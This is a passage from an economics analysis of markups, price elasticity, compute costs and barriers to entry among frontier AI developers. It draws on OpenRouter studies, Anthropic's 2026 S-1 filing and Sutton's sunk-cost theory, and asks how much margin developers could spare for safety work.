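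In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues held quality fixed by comparing companies that sell the same open-weight model. They used 32,539 daily observations of a host, a model and a price. The price elasticity was 0.55 when they compared sales across all models and 1.08 when they compared only hosts of the same model. Their preferred estimate is 1.11 (standard error 0.22, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 1.5), which also accounts for each host's usual popularity with a given model and for daily changes in demand for that model. They called these estimates preliminary. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a shorter account in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, but its abstract gives no elasticity.

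The elasticity of demand between hosts of the same model is a poor guide to a closed developer's market power, because customers can switch hosts without changing models but would have to give up Claude to leave Anthropic.

Lisk's thesis covers closed models. To get prices that varied over time, Lisk grouped models by developer and tier into 20 products and followed them for 27 weeks. The average elasticity was 0.78 assuming that OpenRouter's recorded usage made up half of the relevant market, and 1.10 assuming it made up two thirds. The inverse-elasticity rule only works for elasticities above 1, so a guess about the size of the market determines whether it gives a price 11 times marginal cost or no answer.

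*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* followed 261 model versions and estimated a price elasticity of about 0.7 by comparing versions with one another. It also measured how a version's sales responded when its own list price changed. Allowing for slow reactions, this gave a price coefficient of 0.87 (95% range 0.36 to 1.49), which is almost the same as the elasticity for a version with a small market share.

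| Study | Prices compared | Elasticity | Implied price ÷ marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | 0.05–0.07 | No solution |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Different versions | 0.7 | No solution |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | One version before and after a price change | 0.9 (range 0.4–1.5) | No solution; about 3 at the top of the range |
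| Lisk | Groups of models, for two assumed market sizes | 0.78 or 1.10 | No solution, or 11 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open-weight model | 1.11 | 10 |

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* also worked backwards from a typical gross margin of 73%, which would require a price coefficient of 1.39 for a version priced on its own, or 1.87 for a developer that considers its whole range when setting prices. Because these coefficients are derived from the margin, they can't confirm it, but they suggest that the direct estimates of the coefficient are too low.

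### Why a markup of eleven is not credible

At an elasticity of 1.1, a developer with a marginal cost of $4 per million tokens would charge $44. Such a markup is least plausible in the market where Demirer and colleagues measured the elasticity, because more than 20 companies host some open-weight models, and none could keep its price at ten or eleven times cost while others sold the same model.

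Customers take time to respond to price changes, so estimates based on recent changes miss part of the response. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that about 12% of the eventual response comes in the week of the change, 47% within four weeks and 81% within twelve. If the long-run elasticity were 3, the measured elasticity would be about 0.4 in the first week and 1.4 after four weeks. The delay matters less for hosts of the same model, because OpenRouter can redirect traffic between them automatically.

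Limited capacity also hides some of the demand that a price cut would attract. When a host's chips are busy, a price cut brings in more requests, which slows the service and sends some customers elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues found that higher speed was associated with slightly lower use in their preferred estimate, which they interpreted as a sign that heavy demand was slowing hosts down.

Developers may also charge less than the most profitable price today to win customers for later. If each million tokens sold now brings v dollars of future profit, the rule becomes

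(p − c + v) / p = 1 / E

With a price of $10, a cost of $4 and an elasticity of 1.1, v is about $3.10. A developer that expects that much future business would charge $10 rather than $44, even though its customers are not very sensitive to price. Low elasticity estimates could then be roughly right while markups stay moderate. A developer pricing this way earns less today in the hope of later profits that depend on keeping its lead.

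The choice of marketplace probably biases the estimates in the opposite direction. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of model use, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Its users are mostly app developers who can change models by editing a line of code. Large companies with negotiated contracts are probably less sensitive to price, so the elasticity for the whole market could be lower than OpenRouter's, at least in the short run.

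Markups on large contracts are also hard to estimate, because the seller's profit may not come from the price per token. In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin show that a seller's most profitable contract can have buyers commit to a total budget and then spend it on tokens priced at marginal cost. The seller would profit from the commitment, and an economist looking only at token prices would find no markup.

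### Where customers go when they switch

A developer's market power also depends on where its departing customers go. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter around three releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became popular without visibly taking customers from any of the models Fradkin compared it with. Gemini 2.5 Pro also took no obvious share, although it was free and rationed at the time.

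Fradkin concluded that customers see differences between developers beyond one model being better than another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed popular with programmers even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less ($1.25 per million input tokens against $3) and scored higher on a coding benchmark (72.9% against 60.4%). If most customers who leave one Claude model switch to another Claude model, Anthropic can raise the price of either with less risk of losing customers.

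This loyalty seems to fade over months. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that rivals' newer models took about four fifths of the share that a leading version lost in its first year, while the developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third. Fradkin's method is also crude. It compares use before and after a launch, so it would miss rivals' losses if the whole market was growing quickly.

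Customers keep using closed models even when open-weight ones look like better value. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet accounted for only about 25% of tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025. Nagle and Yue found that closed models averaged 80% of tokens and over 95% of revenue, at about six times the price of open-weight models. Many users chose a closed model even when an open-weight one was cheaper and scored higher.

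Nagle and Yue estimate that the average price would have fallen by more than 70% if all those users had switched. They suggest that switching costs, trust in a brand, and reluctance to use foreign models might explain the gap, but they couldn't separate these causes. The logit model includes all of them in ξ_j, the quality that the data don't record, which a developer can charge for. The dominant cause matters for safety because a developer can lose trust through an accident, while switching costs would protect it from the consequences. The price gap doesn't measure the markup, since closed models may also cost more to run.

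Most businesses already use several suppliers, but that doesn't show how evenly they divide their work. Fradkin found that users of the same coding app used a mix of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. In records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms sent over 90% of their traffic to one model, which looks more like experimentation than dividing work between models. Azure also sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so firms using two models were often buying both from the same developer.

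### The price cuts of July to October 2026

A sudden change in competition can show how developers set prices, even without an estimate of the elasticity of demand. In late July 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of its GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra models by up to 80%. Moonshot had published the parameters of Kimi K3 three days earlier, according to Xu's *AI交易裂缝扩大* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

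If OpenAI had been selling at marginal cost, it could not have made such a cut unless its costs fell similarly or it sold at a loss. If its costs stayed the same and the new price still covered them, the marginal cost of any model whose price fell by 80% was at most a fifth of the old price. That model's old Lerner index was therefore at least 0.8, and its markup at least 5.

That bound depends on both assumptions. OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to run the models at about the same time, or it may have accepted losses to keep customers. It may also have had idle chips, which would have made its marginal cost unusually low. OpenAI may have planned the cuts before Kimi K3's parameters came out, and with only one event, we can't rule out coincidence.

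Plain logit cannot explain OpenAI's 80% price cut by the loss of customers alone. In the numerical example, a developer that lost nearly all its customers to a new rival would lower its margin only from $6 to $4, and its price from $10 to $8. The new rival must also have made the remaining customers much more sensitive to price, or OpenAI must have been pricing for future sales. A random-coefficients model allows for the change in price sensitivity, because customers who used to pay extra for capability can now get something similar for much less.

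Such cuts were unusual. On OpenRouter, developers of closed models changed a version's list price in fewer than 5% of months between 2024 and 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Until then, the cost of a given level of capability had fallen mainly because developers released new models.

TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'* reports that in July Anthropic still took 65.1% of spending on a gateway run by the software company Vercel, with 30% of the tokens. Its average price per token there was therefore about 4.4 times that of all other developers combined. Xu cites an index of the prices customers actually paid for Anthropic's tokens, which fell from over $1.70 per million in mid-September to $0.83 by October. The same index provider put OpenAI's price at $0.45. Part of the fall in Anthropic's price may reflect customers moving to cheaper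 Claude models, since the index averages over everything they bought.

Lower prices brought more use but little more revenue. Spending on tokens by the businesses in Ramp's data barely grew in August and September, and its record in early October was only 1.5% above the August peak. Flat spending points to an elasticity of about 1 for the market as a whole, although Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, read Ramp's data as showing that demand is highly sensitive to price. If demand were more elastic, spending would have risen more as prices fell. The true elasticity may be lower than 1, because some of the extra use would have come anyway as businesses found new tasks for AI.

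Each developer's own elasticity is higher than the market's, because a developer that cuts its price also takes customers from rivals. So each has a reason to cut prices even when the cuts reduce everyone's profit. Competition could therefore erode the margins that might otherwise pay for safety work, and it seems to have done so within days on OpenAI's cheaper models. Anthropic's tokens still sold for almost twice as much as OpenAI's in October, which suggests that its customers did not see the two companies' models as interchangeable.

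## Estimating markups from costs and company accounts

Economists can also estimate a markup by comparing what a developer earns with what it spends to serve its customers. This method requires cost data, but not knowledge of how customers respond to prices. Anthropic kept most of its cost data private until it filed to list its shares in October 2026.

### Gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of revenue. For a model developer, that cost usually includes payment fees, customer support and the computing used to answer customers' requests, but not training, researchers' pay or marketing. If all of the cost of revenue rose in proportion to sales, and no other cost did, gross margin would equal the Lerner index.

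In real accounts, the gross margin can be lower or higher than the Lerner index. A support team may stay the same size when traffic rises by 1%, so its pay lowers the gross margin but not the Lerner index. Sales commissions can have the opposite effect. The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). If a marketplace keeps 20 cents of each dollar, those 20 cents are a marginal cost. A developer that books them as a marketing expense leaves them out of its gross margin, which then looks higher.

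Press reports from before the accounts were published put OpenAI's gross margin at 40% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, and Anthropic's at minus 94% in 2024, with about 40% expected for 2025. A gross margin g corresponds to a markup of 1 / (1 − g), so 40% gives a markup of 1.67 and 33% gives 1.49. Minus 94% gives 0.52, which means Anthropic would have spent $1.94 for each dollar of sales. Even then, its price may have been above marginal cost, because a young company often pays for chips before it has enough customers to use them fully.

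OpenAI's reported gross margin is 33%, but Zitron's figures from the company's audited accounts give 43%, or a markup of 1.74. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, the *Financial Times* verified the accounts. Both margins could be right if they are based on different classifications of costs. Free users affect the markup estimate even more. If they used 40 to 50% of the computing, as Sevilla and colleagues estimate, and all the direct costs were computing, the 43% margin implies a markup on paid use of between 2.9 and 3.5.

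About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, or roughly $6.1 billion, went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors. Microsoft's prices presumably include a profit, as do the prices of the chips in its data centres. A developer's books therefore show only the last markup in the chain. That is the markup that matters for the developer's own safety budget, but OpenAI could have a thin margin while its suppliers have large ones.

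### The production approach

Jan De Loecker and Frederic Warzynski published another method in 2012, in a study of Slovenian manufacturers. The method requires one input that the company can adjust freely, such as rented chips. Suppose a developer buys V chip-hours at w each, produces Q tokens and sells them at p each. The markup can then be derived in three steps.

1. One more chip-hour costs w and adds ∂Q/∂V tokens, so the marginal cost of a token is c = w / (∂Q/∂V).
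2. The output elasticity θ is the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1% more of the input, or θ = (∂Q/∂V) × V / Q. Substituting this gives c = wV / (θQ).
3. Dividing the price by this cost gives p / c = θ / s, where s = wV / (pQ) is the input's share of revenue.

In the running example, the developer charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 on computing, so s is 0.4. If 1% more chips produce 1% more tokens, θ is 1 and the markup is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, as before. If bottlenecks mean that 1% more chips produce only 0.9% more tokens, θ is 0.9 and the markup is 2.25. If heavier traffic lets each chip answer more requests at once, θ might be 1.1 and the markup 2.75.

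Economists normally estimate θ from records of output at many companies, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they don't publish how many tokens each chip produces. Revenue can't replace token counts, because a profit-maximizing developer adds chips until the last dollar spent on them brings in one more dollar of revenue. At that point the elasticity of revenue equals s, so the formula gives a markup of 1 regardless of the true markup.

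Compute also only partly fits the method, because developers commit to much of it years ahead. Short-term rentals are the flexible part, and Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on them in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute bill. The formula must value chips at the short-term price, which is what one more chip would cost, rather than at the average price Anthropic paid.

### Anthropic's filing

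Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, on October 26. It added third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, according to Anthropic's (2026) pricing announcement. That doesn't mean the SEC vouches for the numbers, and Rijo notes that the 2026 figures are unaudited. But investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing, so it deserves more trust than leaks or estimates.

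EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent that amount in the first half of 2026. Sacra reports $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone. Second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times that quarter's compute expense, so it is possible to split the first-half total between the two quarters.

| 2026, billions of dollars | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
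|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | about 3.4 | about 5.6 | 9.86 |
| Revenue ÷ compute and infrastructure | about 1.4 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating result | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 |

In early 2025 the ratio was only about 0.40, according to Lorica. Anthropic's operating result is a much better guide to the business than its net loss. The company's net loss was $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but $21.9 billion of that came from non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing instruments. Those notes cost Anthropic more on paper when investors think the company is worth more.

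The compute and infrastructure expense covers both training and serving customers, which prevents a clean estimate of the markup. If two developers both had Anthropic's third-quarter accounts, but one used 75% of its computing to serve customers and the other used 25%, the first would have a markup of 2.3 and the second a markup of 6.9.

### Markups under different splits

The table below applies several illustrative splits to Anthropic's figures, since Anthropic doesn't publish the real one. The calculation uses the average price of compute and assumes an output elasticity of 1 and no other costs that rise with sales.

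| Share of compute that serves customers | Markup, Q2 | Markup, Q3 | Lerner index, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| 75% | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.71 |
| 35% | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.80 |

The 100% row is a floor. Anthropic certainly trains models, so the true markup over average compute cost must be higher than 1.7.

The estimate that 35% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers comes from the 40% gross margin the company reportedly expected for 2025. At that margin, serving customers costs 60 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, so serving customers cost about $1.5 billion, or 35% of the $4.4 billion it spent on compute. The share may well have changed since, because revenue has grown much faster than compute spending.

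A newer estimate from PitchBook (2026), an investment data company, fits the filing badly. It put Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44% before the accounts came out. That implies direct costs of $6.5 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense that quarter, including training, was $5.6 billion. The estimate can be right only if Anthropic's other direct costs, such as marketplace commissions, came to $0.9 billion plus everything it spent on computing for training. If training took half of the compute, those other costs would have been about $3.7 billion.

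Accounting for marketplace commissions and the higher price of short-term chips lowers the estimated markup. If half of the compute served customers in the third quarter, the markup was 3.4. If short-term chips cost twice as much as chips under long contracts, valuing all the serving compute at the short-term price would lower the markup to 2.3. If marketplaces instead kept 20% of the 48% of sales that go through them, the markup would be 2.6. Short-term compute does cost more, so some correction is needed, but both the factor of two and the 20% commission are invented.

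The change between quarters gives another rough check on the markup. From the second quarter to the third, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute expense by $4.3 billion. If all the added compute served customers, each extra dollar spent on it brought in $1.25 of revenue. If half of it did, each extra dollar spent on serving customers brought in $2.51. In both cases, the markup on the added business looks lower than the average markup calculated with the same share of compute serving customers. This fits with Anthropic having to buy expensive chips while cutting prices, but a large training run that began in July would produce the same pattern.

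### The price of hosting open-weight models

Outsiders can also estimate the cost of running a model without seeing anyone's accounts. A company that hosts an open-weight model can't charge less than the model costs to run for long, so where many hosts sell the same model, the lowest price that lasts is a ceiling on its running cost.

Suppose several hosts sell an open-weight model for $5 per million tokens, and a closed model of the same size sells for $10. The closed model then costs at most $5 per million tokens to run, so its markup (price divided by cost) is at least 2. If it actually costs $4, the markup is 2.5, so using the open-weight price as the cost underestimates it.

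The price comparisons in the previous section suggest much higher markups. If closed and open-weight models cost the same to run, the price gap that Nagle and Yue found implies a markup of at least 6, and the gap that Demirer and colleagues found implies at least 10.

Anthropic's accounts make such markups hard to believe for the company as a whole. For a markup of 6 in the third quarter, serving customers could have taken only 29% of its compute expense, and for a markup of 10, only 17%. More likely, Claude costs more to run than the open-weight models in those comparisons. If it costs twice as much, the markup of 6 falls to 3, and serving customers takes a more plausible 57% of compute expense.

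Developers of closed models don't publish the models' sizes, so outsiders can't check this directly. The hosted price of a large open-weight model is probably a better guide to the cost of running a large closed model than the price of a small open-weight model. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Sacra, and American hosts sell access to it.

The benchmark can fail in other ways.

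- A host may sell below cost to win customers, which would make closed models' markups look too high.
- Some hosts compress a model so that it runs on fewer chips, and then sell a slightly worse product at a lower price.
- A large developer may run models more cheaply than a small host does, because it has more traffic to spread across its chips. Its markup would then be higher than the benchmark suggests.
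- Models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Anthropic reports that each new release cuts the cost per task by 25 to 45%, according to Armstrong (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, so a comparison of prices per token can make a closed model look dearer than it is.

Together, the accounts and the hosting prices suggest that Anthropic's average markup was roughly 2 to 5 in the third quarter of 2026. By the inverse-elasticity rule, the 75% and 35% rows imply elasticities of 1.8 and 1.3, both higher than the direct estimates from OpenRouter. This supports the suspicion that the OpenRouter estimates understate how sensitive customers are to price. The average also hides differences between models. Fable 5.1 sold for $50 per million output tokens and Sonnet 5.5 for $10, but the filing reports compute as a single line, so it is unclear how much of that gap reflects a difference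 in cost.

### Is training a fixed cost or a running cost?

In most industries, a markup of 3 or 4 would look like a sign of large profits. Whether it means that here depends on how to treat the cost of training, and people who have studied the filing disagree about that.

One view is that training is a fixed cost, like the clinical trials for a new drug. The developer pays it once and recovers it through the markup on every reply. Altman and Amodei reason this way when they say that each model earns back its own cost. On this view, a high markup is normal, and there is no economic rent until the model has earned more than it cost to train.

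The other view is that training is a running cost, because a developer that stopped training would soon have nothing to sell. Armstrong compares the business to Hollywood, where a studio depends on its next film. Lorica argues that Anthropic can't easily slow its model development, since cutting research might raise margins for a while but would give competitors an opportunity.

Both sides can agree on the Lerner index because it uses marginal cost, and answering one more request takes no extra training. They disagree about how much of the margin is available for anything besides training.

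The best evidence on how long models keep earning revenue is Anthropic's disclosure that versions released in the six months before September 30 produced more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Armstrong concludes that a frontier model has a "six-month half-life". But Anthropic was growing so fast that older models would have lost share even if their sales had held steady. Models released by the end of March earned all of the first quarter's $4.73 billion and less than 20% of the third quarter's $16.96 billion, or under $3.39 billion. Their revenue therefore fell by at least 28% in six months. It may have halved, but a 28% fall would mean a half-life of about a year.

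The decline also overstates what Anthropic would have lost had it released no new models, because some customers left the older models for newer Claude models. Without those newer models, though, more of these customers would have gone to rivals.

The next table shows how much the treatment of training costs changes Anthropic's third-quarter profit, as a share of revenue, for three of the illustrative splits. It leaves out the $2.0 billion donation charge, which has little to do with selling models.

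| Treatment of training | 75% of compute serves customers | 50% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already spent, so ignored | 23% | 38% | 46% |
| Charged one quarter later, when the new models earn | 15% | 21% | 25% |
| Running cost, charged at once | 8% | 8% | 8% |

If half of its compute served customers, Anthropic made $6.4 billion in the quarter before training costs, $3.6 billion after subtracting the previous quarter's training costs, or $1.4 billion after subtracting all of the current quarter's instead. Only the $1.4 billion, in the bottom row, doesn't depend on a guess about the split, because moving a dollar from serving to training raises the markup and the training bill by the same amount.

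Profit before training costs shows what Anthropic would earn if it stopped training and kept its customers, so it overstates rent for a company that plans to keep training. Expensing training immediately understates rent while the company is growing, because part of the current bill pays for bigger models that will earn more later. If the training bill stopped growing, the two lower rows would give the same profit. The dispute about short-lived models therefore matters less for a mature developer than for one whose compute bill nearly doubles in a quarter.

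Some benefits of training may also outlast the model. By September 2026, the business customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, and they had stayed through several generations of Claude. The spending figure excludes individual subscribers and counts only customers that meet certain conditions. If training builds skills and relationships that last for years, part of its cost is an investment, and the running-cost view understates Anthropic's profit.

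Economic rent is smaller than any of these profits, because investors need a return. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to Armstrong, so it had used up less than $10 billion. A 20% yearly return on that amount would be about $0.5 billion a quarter. This leaves up to $0.9 billion of rent in the third quarter if training counts as a running cost, and nothing if the donations count as a cost too. Investors who backed several developers, knowing that most might fail, would want much more than 20% from the one that succeeded.

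How much safety work a developer could afford depends partly on whether it has to keep training models to keep its customers. If Anthropic does, it had at most $1.4 billion to spare in the quarter, not the $6.4 billion that a legislator might infer from a markup of 3.4 alone. Any further safety spending would have to come out of the training budget or from investors. The 15% adjusted operating margin that Nolan reports looks more comfortable, but it leaves out stock-based pay, and researchers would probably ask for cash if they didn't get shares.

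OpenAI lost $1.7 billion in 2025 even with all of its research and development spending left out, so it had no rent that year to spend on safety, however training costs are treated. It may still have had a markup well above 1 on its paying customers.

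## Barriers to entering the frontier

A market with few sellers can still have low prices if newcomers can enter it quickly. Suppose two airlines fly the only route between two cities. If they raise fares, a third airline with a spare plane can fly the route for a month at a lower fare, take the profit and leave. The threat of entry holds fares down even if no airline enters. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig, who developed this theory in 1982, called such markets contestable.

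The third airline can risk entering because it can use its plane on another route afterwards, but a developer that gives up has no such use for a finished training run. Suppose a newcomer spends $3 billion on training and $4 on computing per million tokens, as in the earlier example. At $10 per million tokens, it must sell 500 trillion tokens to break even. But the incumbents have already paid for their own training, so they can cut their price to $5 and still earn $1 per million tokens above their computing costs. The newcomer would then need to sell 3,000 trillion tokens to break even. If it expects this response, it stays out, and the incumbents never have to cut their price.

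Current margins would reward a newcomer well if they lasted. Anthropic put its cost of revenue at $4.8 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, a gross margin of 85% (Nicolas, 2026, *The moat is moot*). One analyst gets about 65% after adding cloud partners' fees and the computing for free users. Prices are therefore about 7 times cost by the first measure and 3 times by the second. Barriers to entry affect both how long these margins last and how long a leading developer can spend on testing before someone overtakes it.

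### Training cost and compute contracts

The final training run is a small part of the cost of competing. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). That count covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN's LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Another user replied that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

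If a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour (both illustrative numbers), training with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $210 million. Anthropic spent 47 times as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but that also covered serving customers, experiments and other models. A newcomer could postpone the cost of serving customers, but it would need many experiments to find out what to train. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

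Frontier developers also book computing years ahead. By 10 November, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It expects to incur about half of that before the end of 2030. Eight days earlier, when the total was $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion of it either could be terminated by Anthropic or depended on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). The other 76% was fixed.

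These contracts deter entry partly by using up chips that a newcomer would need. They also make incumbents more willing to cut prices to compete with a newcomer, an effect the economist Avinash Dixit analysed in 1980. A company that has paid for capacity in advance gains from selling it at almost any price. In the example, the $4 cost of computing would fall close to zero while the incumbent had idle chips. Anthropic had few spare chips in the third quarter of 2026, when it was renting extra capacity at short notice, so this threat would become serious only if supply caught up with demand.

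But the compute contracts also put the incumbent at risk if demand falls short. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. The $13.8 billion of future revenue they have contracted for is about 1.5% of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Amodei has said that the company plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is weak.

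Payments of $70.7 billion are due in the 12 months after September 2026, or about $5.9 billion a month. A developer with bills that large would find it very expensive to shut down its systems over a safety problem. Delaying one new model would cost less, because the chips could keep serving customers of existing models.

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model ranked third on a leaderboard of user votes. *Concentrating Intelligence*, by Korinek and Vipra, treats this as a sign of how contestable the frontier is for someone willing to spend enough. The required scale has grown since then. According to *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's collection of findings, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which implies a roughly ninefold increase by June 2026.

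xAI's later history also suggests that building a good model is easier than selling one. It has no more than about 1% of business API spending, while its owner, SpaceX, rents computing to Anthropic. One of these contracts is worth $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital.

### Suppliers that are also owners and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, compete with it, own part of it and buy its models. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that would help them compete, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

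Anthropic receives funding from its cloud providers and has committed to spend money with them. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more, according to capefearadvisors, citing Amazon's quarterly report. Amazon also provides a credit line that becomes available as it delivers computing. In return, Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon, $121.3 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, even if it leaves the capacity unused, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The partners' ownership gives them limited control. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", according to its *S-1/A-3*, an amendment to its IPO filing.

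Such partnerships can help newcomers. Anthropic got money and chips this way when Microsoft was backing OpenAI. But as of late 2026, all three cloud companies already have a large stake in an existing developer. One of Korinek and Vipra's two main concerns about competition in AI is vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. A cloud company could deny chips to a rival developer, although it would lose that developer's payments.

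Anthropic is trying to depend less on its computing suppliers. It has agreed to pay $125.2 billion over five-year leases for data centres that partners will build and manage. It has also spent years on software that moves work between chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can bargain with each supplier. A newcomer would have neither the leases nor the software, but it could still rent chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers together probably use less than half, and expects their share to grow.

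### People, user data and switching costs

Few people have run a large training project, and a newcomer has to hire some of them away. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Fifty such bonuses would cost $5 billion. But people who leave take their knowledge with them, and California, where most American frontier developers are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI to start their own company. Enough money can get a company past this barrier, and Meta was launching what it calls frontier models 16 months after Altman's remark.

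Incumbents can also learn from their users where their models fail. The Interconnects newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes training on user feedback as part of the first clear technical area in which closed developers could dominate. If better models attract more users, and those users help improve the models further, the market can tip, meaning a small early lead grows until one seller has nearly the whole market. Tipping is Korinek and Vipra's other main concern.

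The advantage developers gain from training on user data looks weak so far. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business API spending even though OpenAI has always had many more users. Customers can also refuse to share their data for training, so some of the most valuable ones, such as those in finance and law, may contribute little.

Switching costs seem to be the lowest barrier, since most businesses use several suppliers and few have long contracts. A newcomer with a better model could win customers within months. But it could lose them just as fast, which makes entry less attractive to anyone who has to recover a large sunk cost.

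### Why a larger market may not bring more developers

Growth in AI spending may not make room for more developers at the frontier. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton showed that the effect of market size on the number of companies depends on what determines their sunk costs. If technology fixes those costs, as with the cost of building the smallest efficient factory, a larger market supports more companies. If companies choose how much to spend because buyers reward quality, the costs, which Sutton called endogenous, grow with the market.

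Suppose buyers spend $160 billion on models during one generation, and four equal developers share the sales. If the elasticity of total demand is 1, Cournot's formula gives a Lerner index of 0.25. Each developer sells $40 billion and keeps $10 billion after the cost of computing, which is just enough to pay for training that costs $10 billion. Now suppose the market quadruples to $640 billion.

If a competitive model still costs $10 billion to train, each of the four developers earns $40 billion before training costs, which attracts new entrants until there are eight developers. Each then sells $80 billion with a Lerner index of 0.125, which again leaves $10 billion, just enough to cover training.

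If buyers reward quality, however, the four developers compete by spending more on training. Suppose that making a model 1% better takes 4.5% more training spending. In the original market, a 1% improvement costs $0.45 billion and, in Sutton's model, brings in $0.45 billion of extra profit, so no developer has a reason to spend more. In the larger market, the same improvement brings in $1.8 billion, so all four raise their spending until another 1% also costs $1.8 billion, which happens when each spends $40 billion. A fifth developer would stay out because, with five in the market, each would earn $25.6 billion before training costs, but competition would push each to spend about $36 billion on training.

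The number of developers N that the market can support follows from

N + 1/N − 2 = β / 2

where β is the percentage increase in spending that buys 1% more quality. With β at 4.5, N is 4. The size of the market doesn't appear in the formula.

Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Industries that sold nearly identical goods, such as salt, could become much less concentrated in larger countries, while heavily advertised ones stayed concentrated even there.

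Buyers of AI models pay for quality. According to Nicolas, closed models on OpenRouter in October 2026 cost an average of $0.52 per million tokens, compared with $0.084 for open-weight models, yet they received 72% of spending. Closed models were 6.2 times as expensive as open-weight ones, up from 4.3 times in January. The averages also reflect changes in which models people chose, so the premium for the same quality gap may not have risen. Sutton's theory would predict more sellers for routine work, where many businesses now default to cheaper models.

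The example also shows why growth may not fund safety. In the larger market, each of the four developers earns four times as much before training costs but still has nothing left after paying them. A developer that moved $1 billion from training to protecting outsiders would fall behind in quality.

### Open models, copying and cheaper training

Open-weight models let a company enter the market without training anything. How much they threaten the leaders depends on how far behind they are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. By that measure, on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Using its own capability index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared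 with three months in its earlier estimate.

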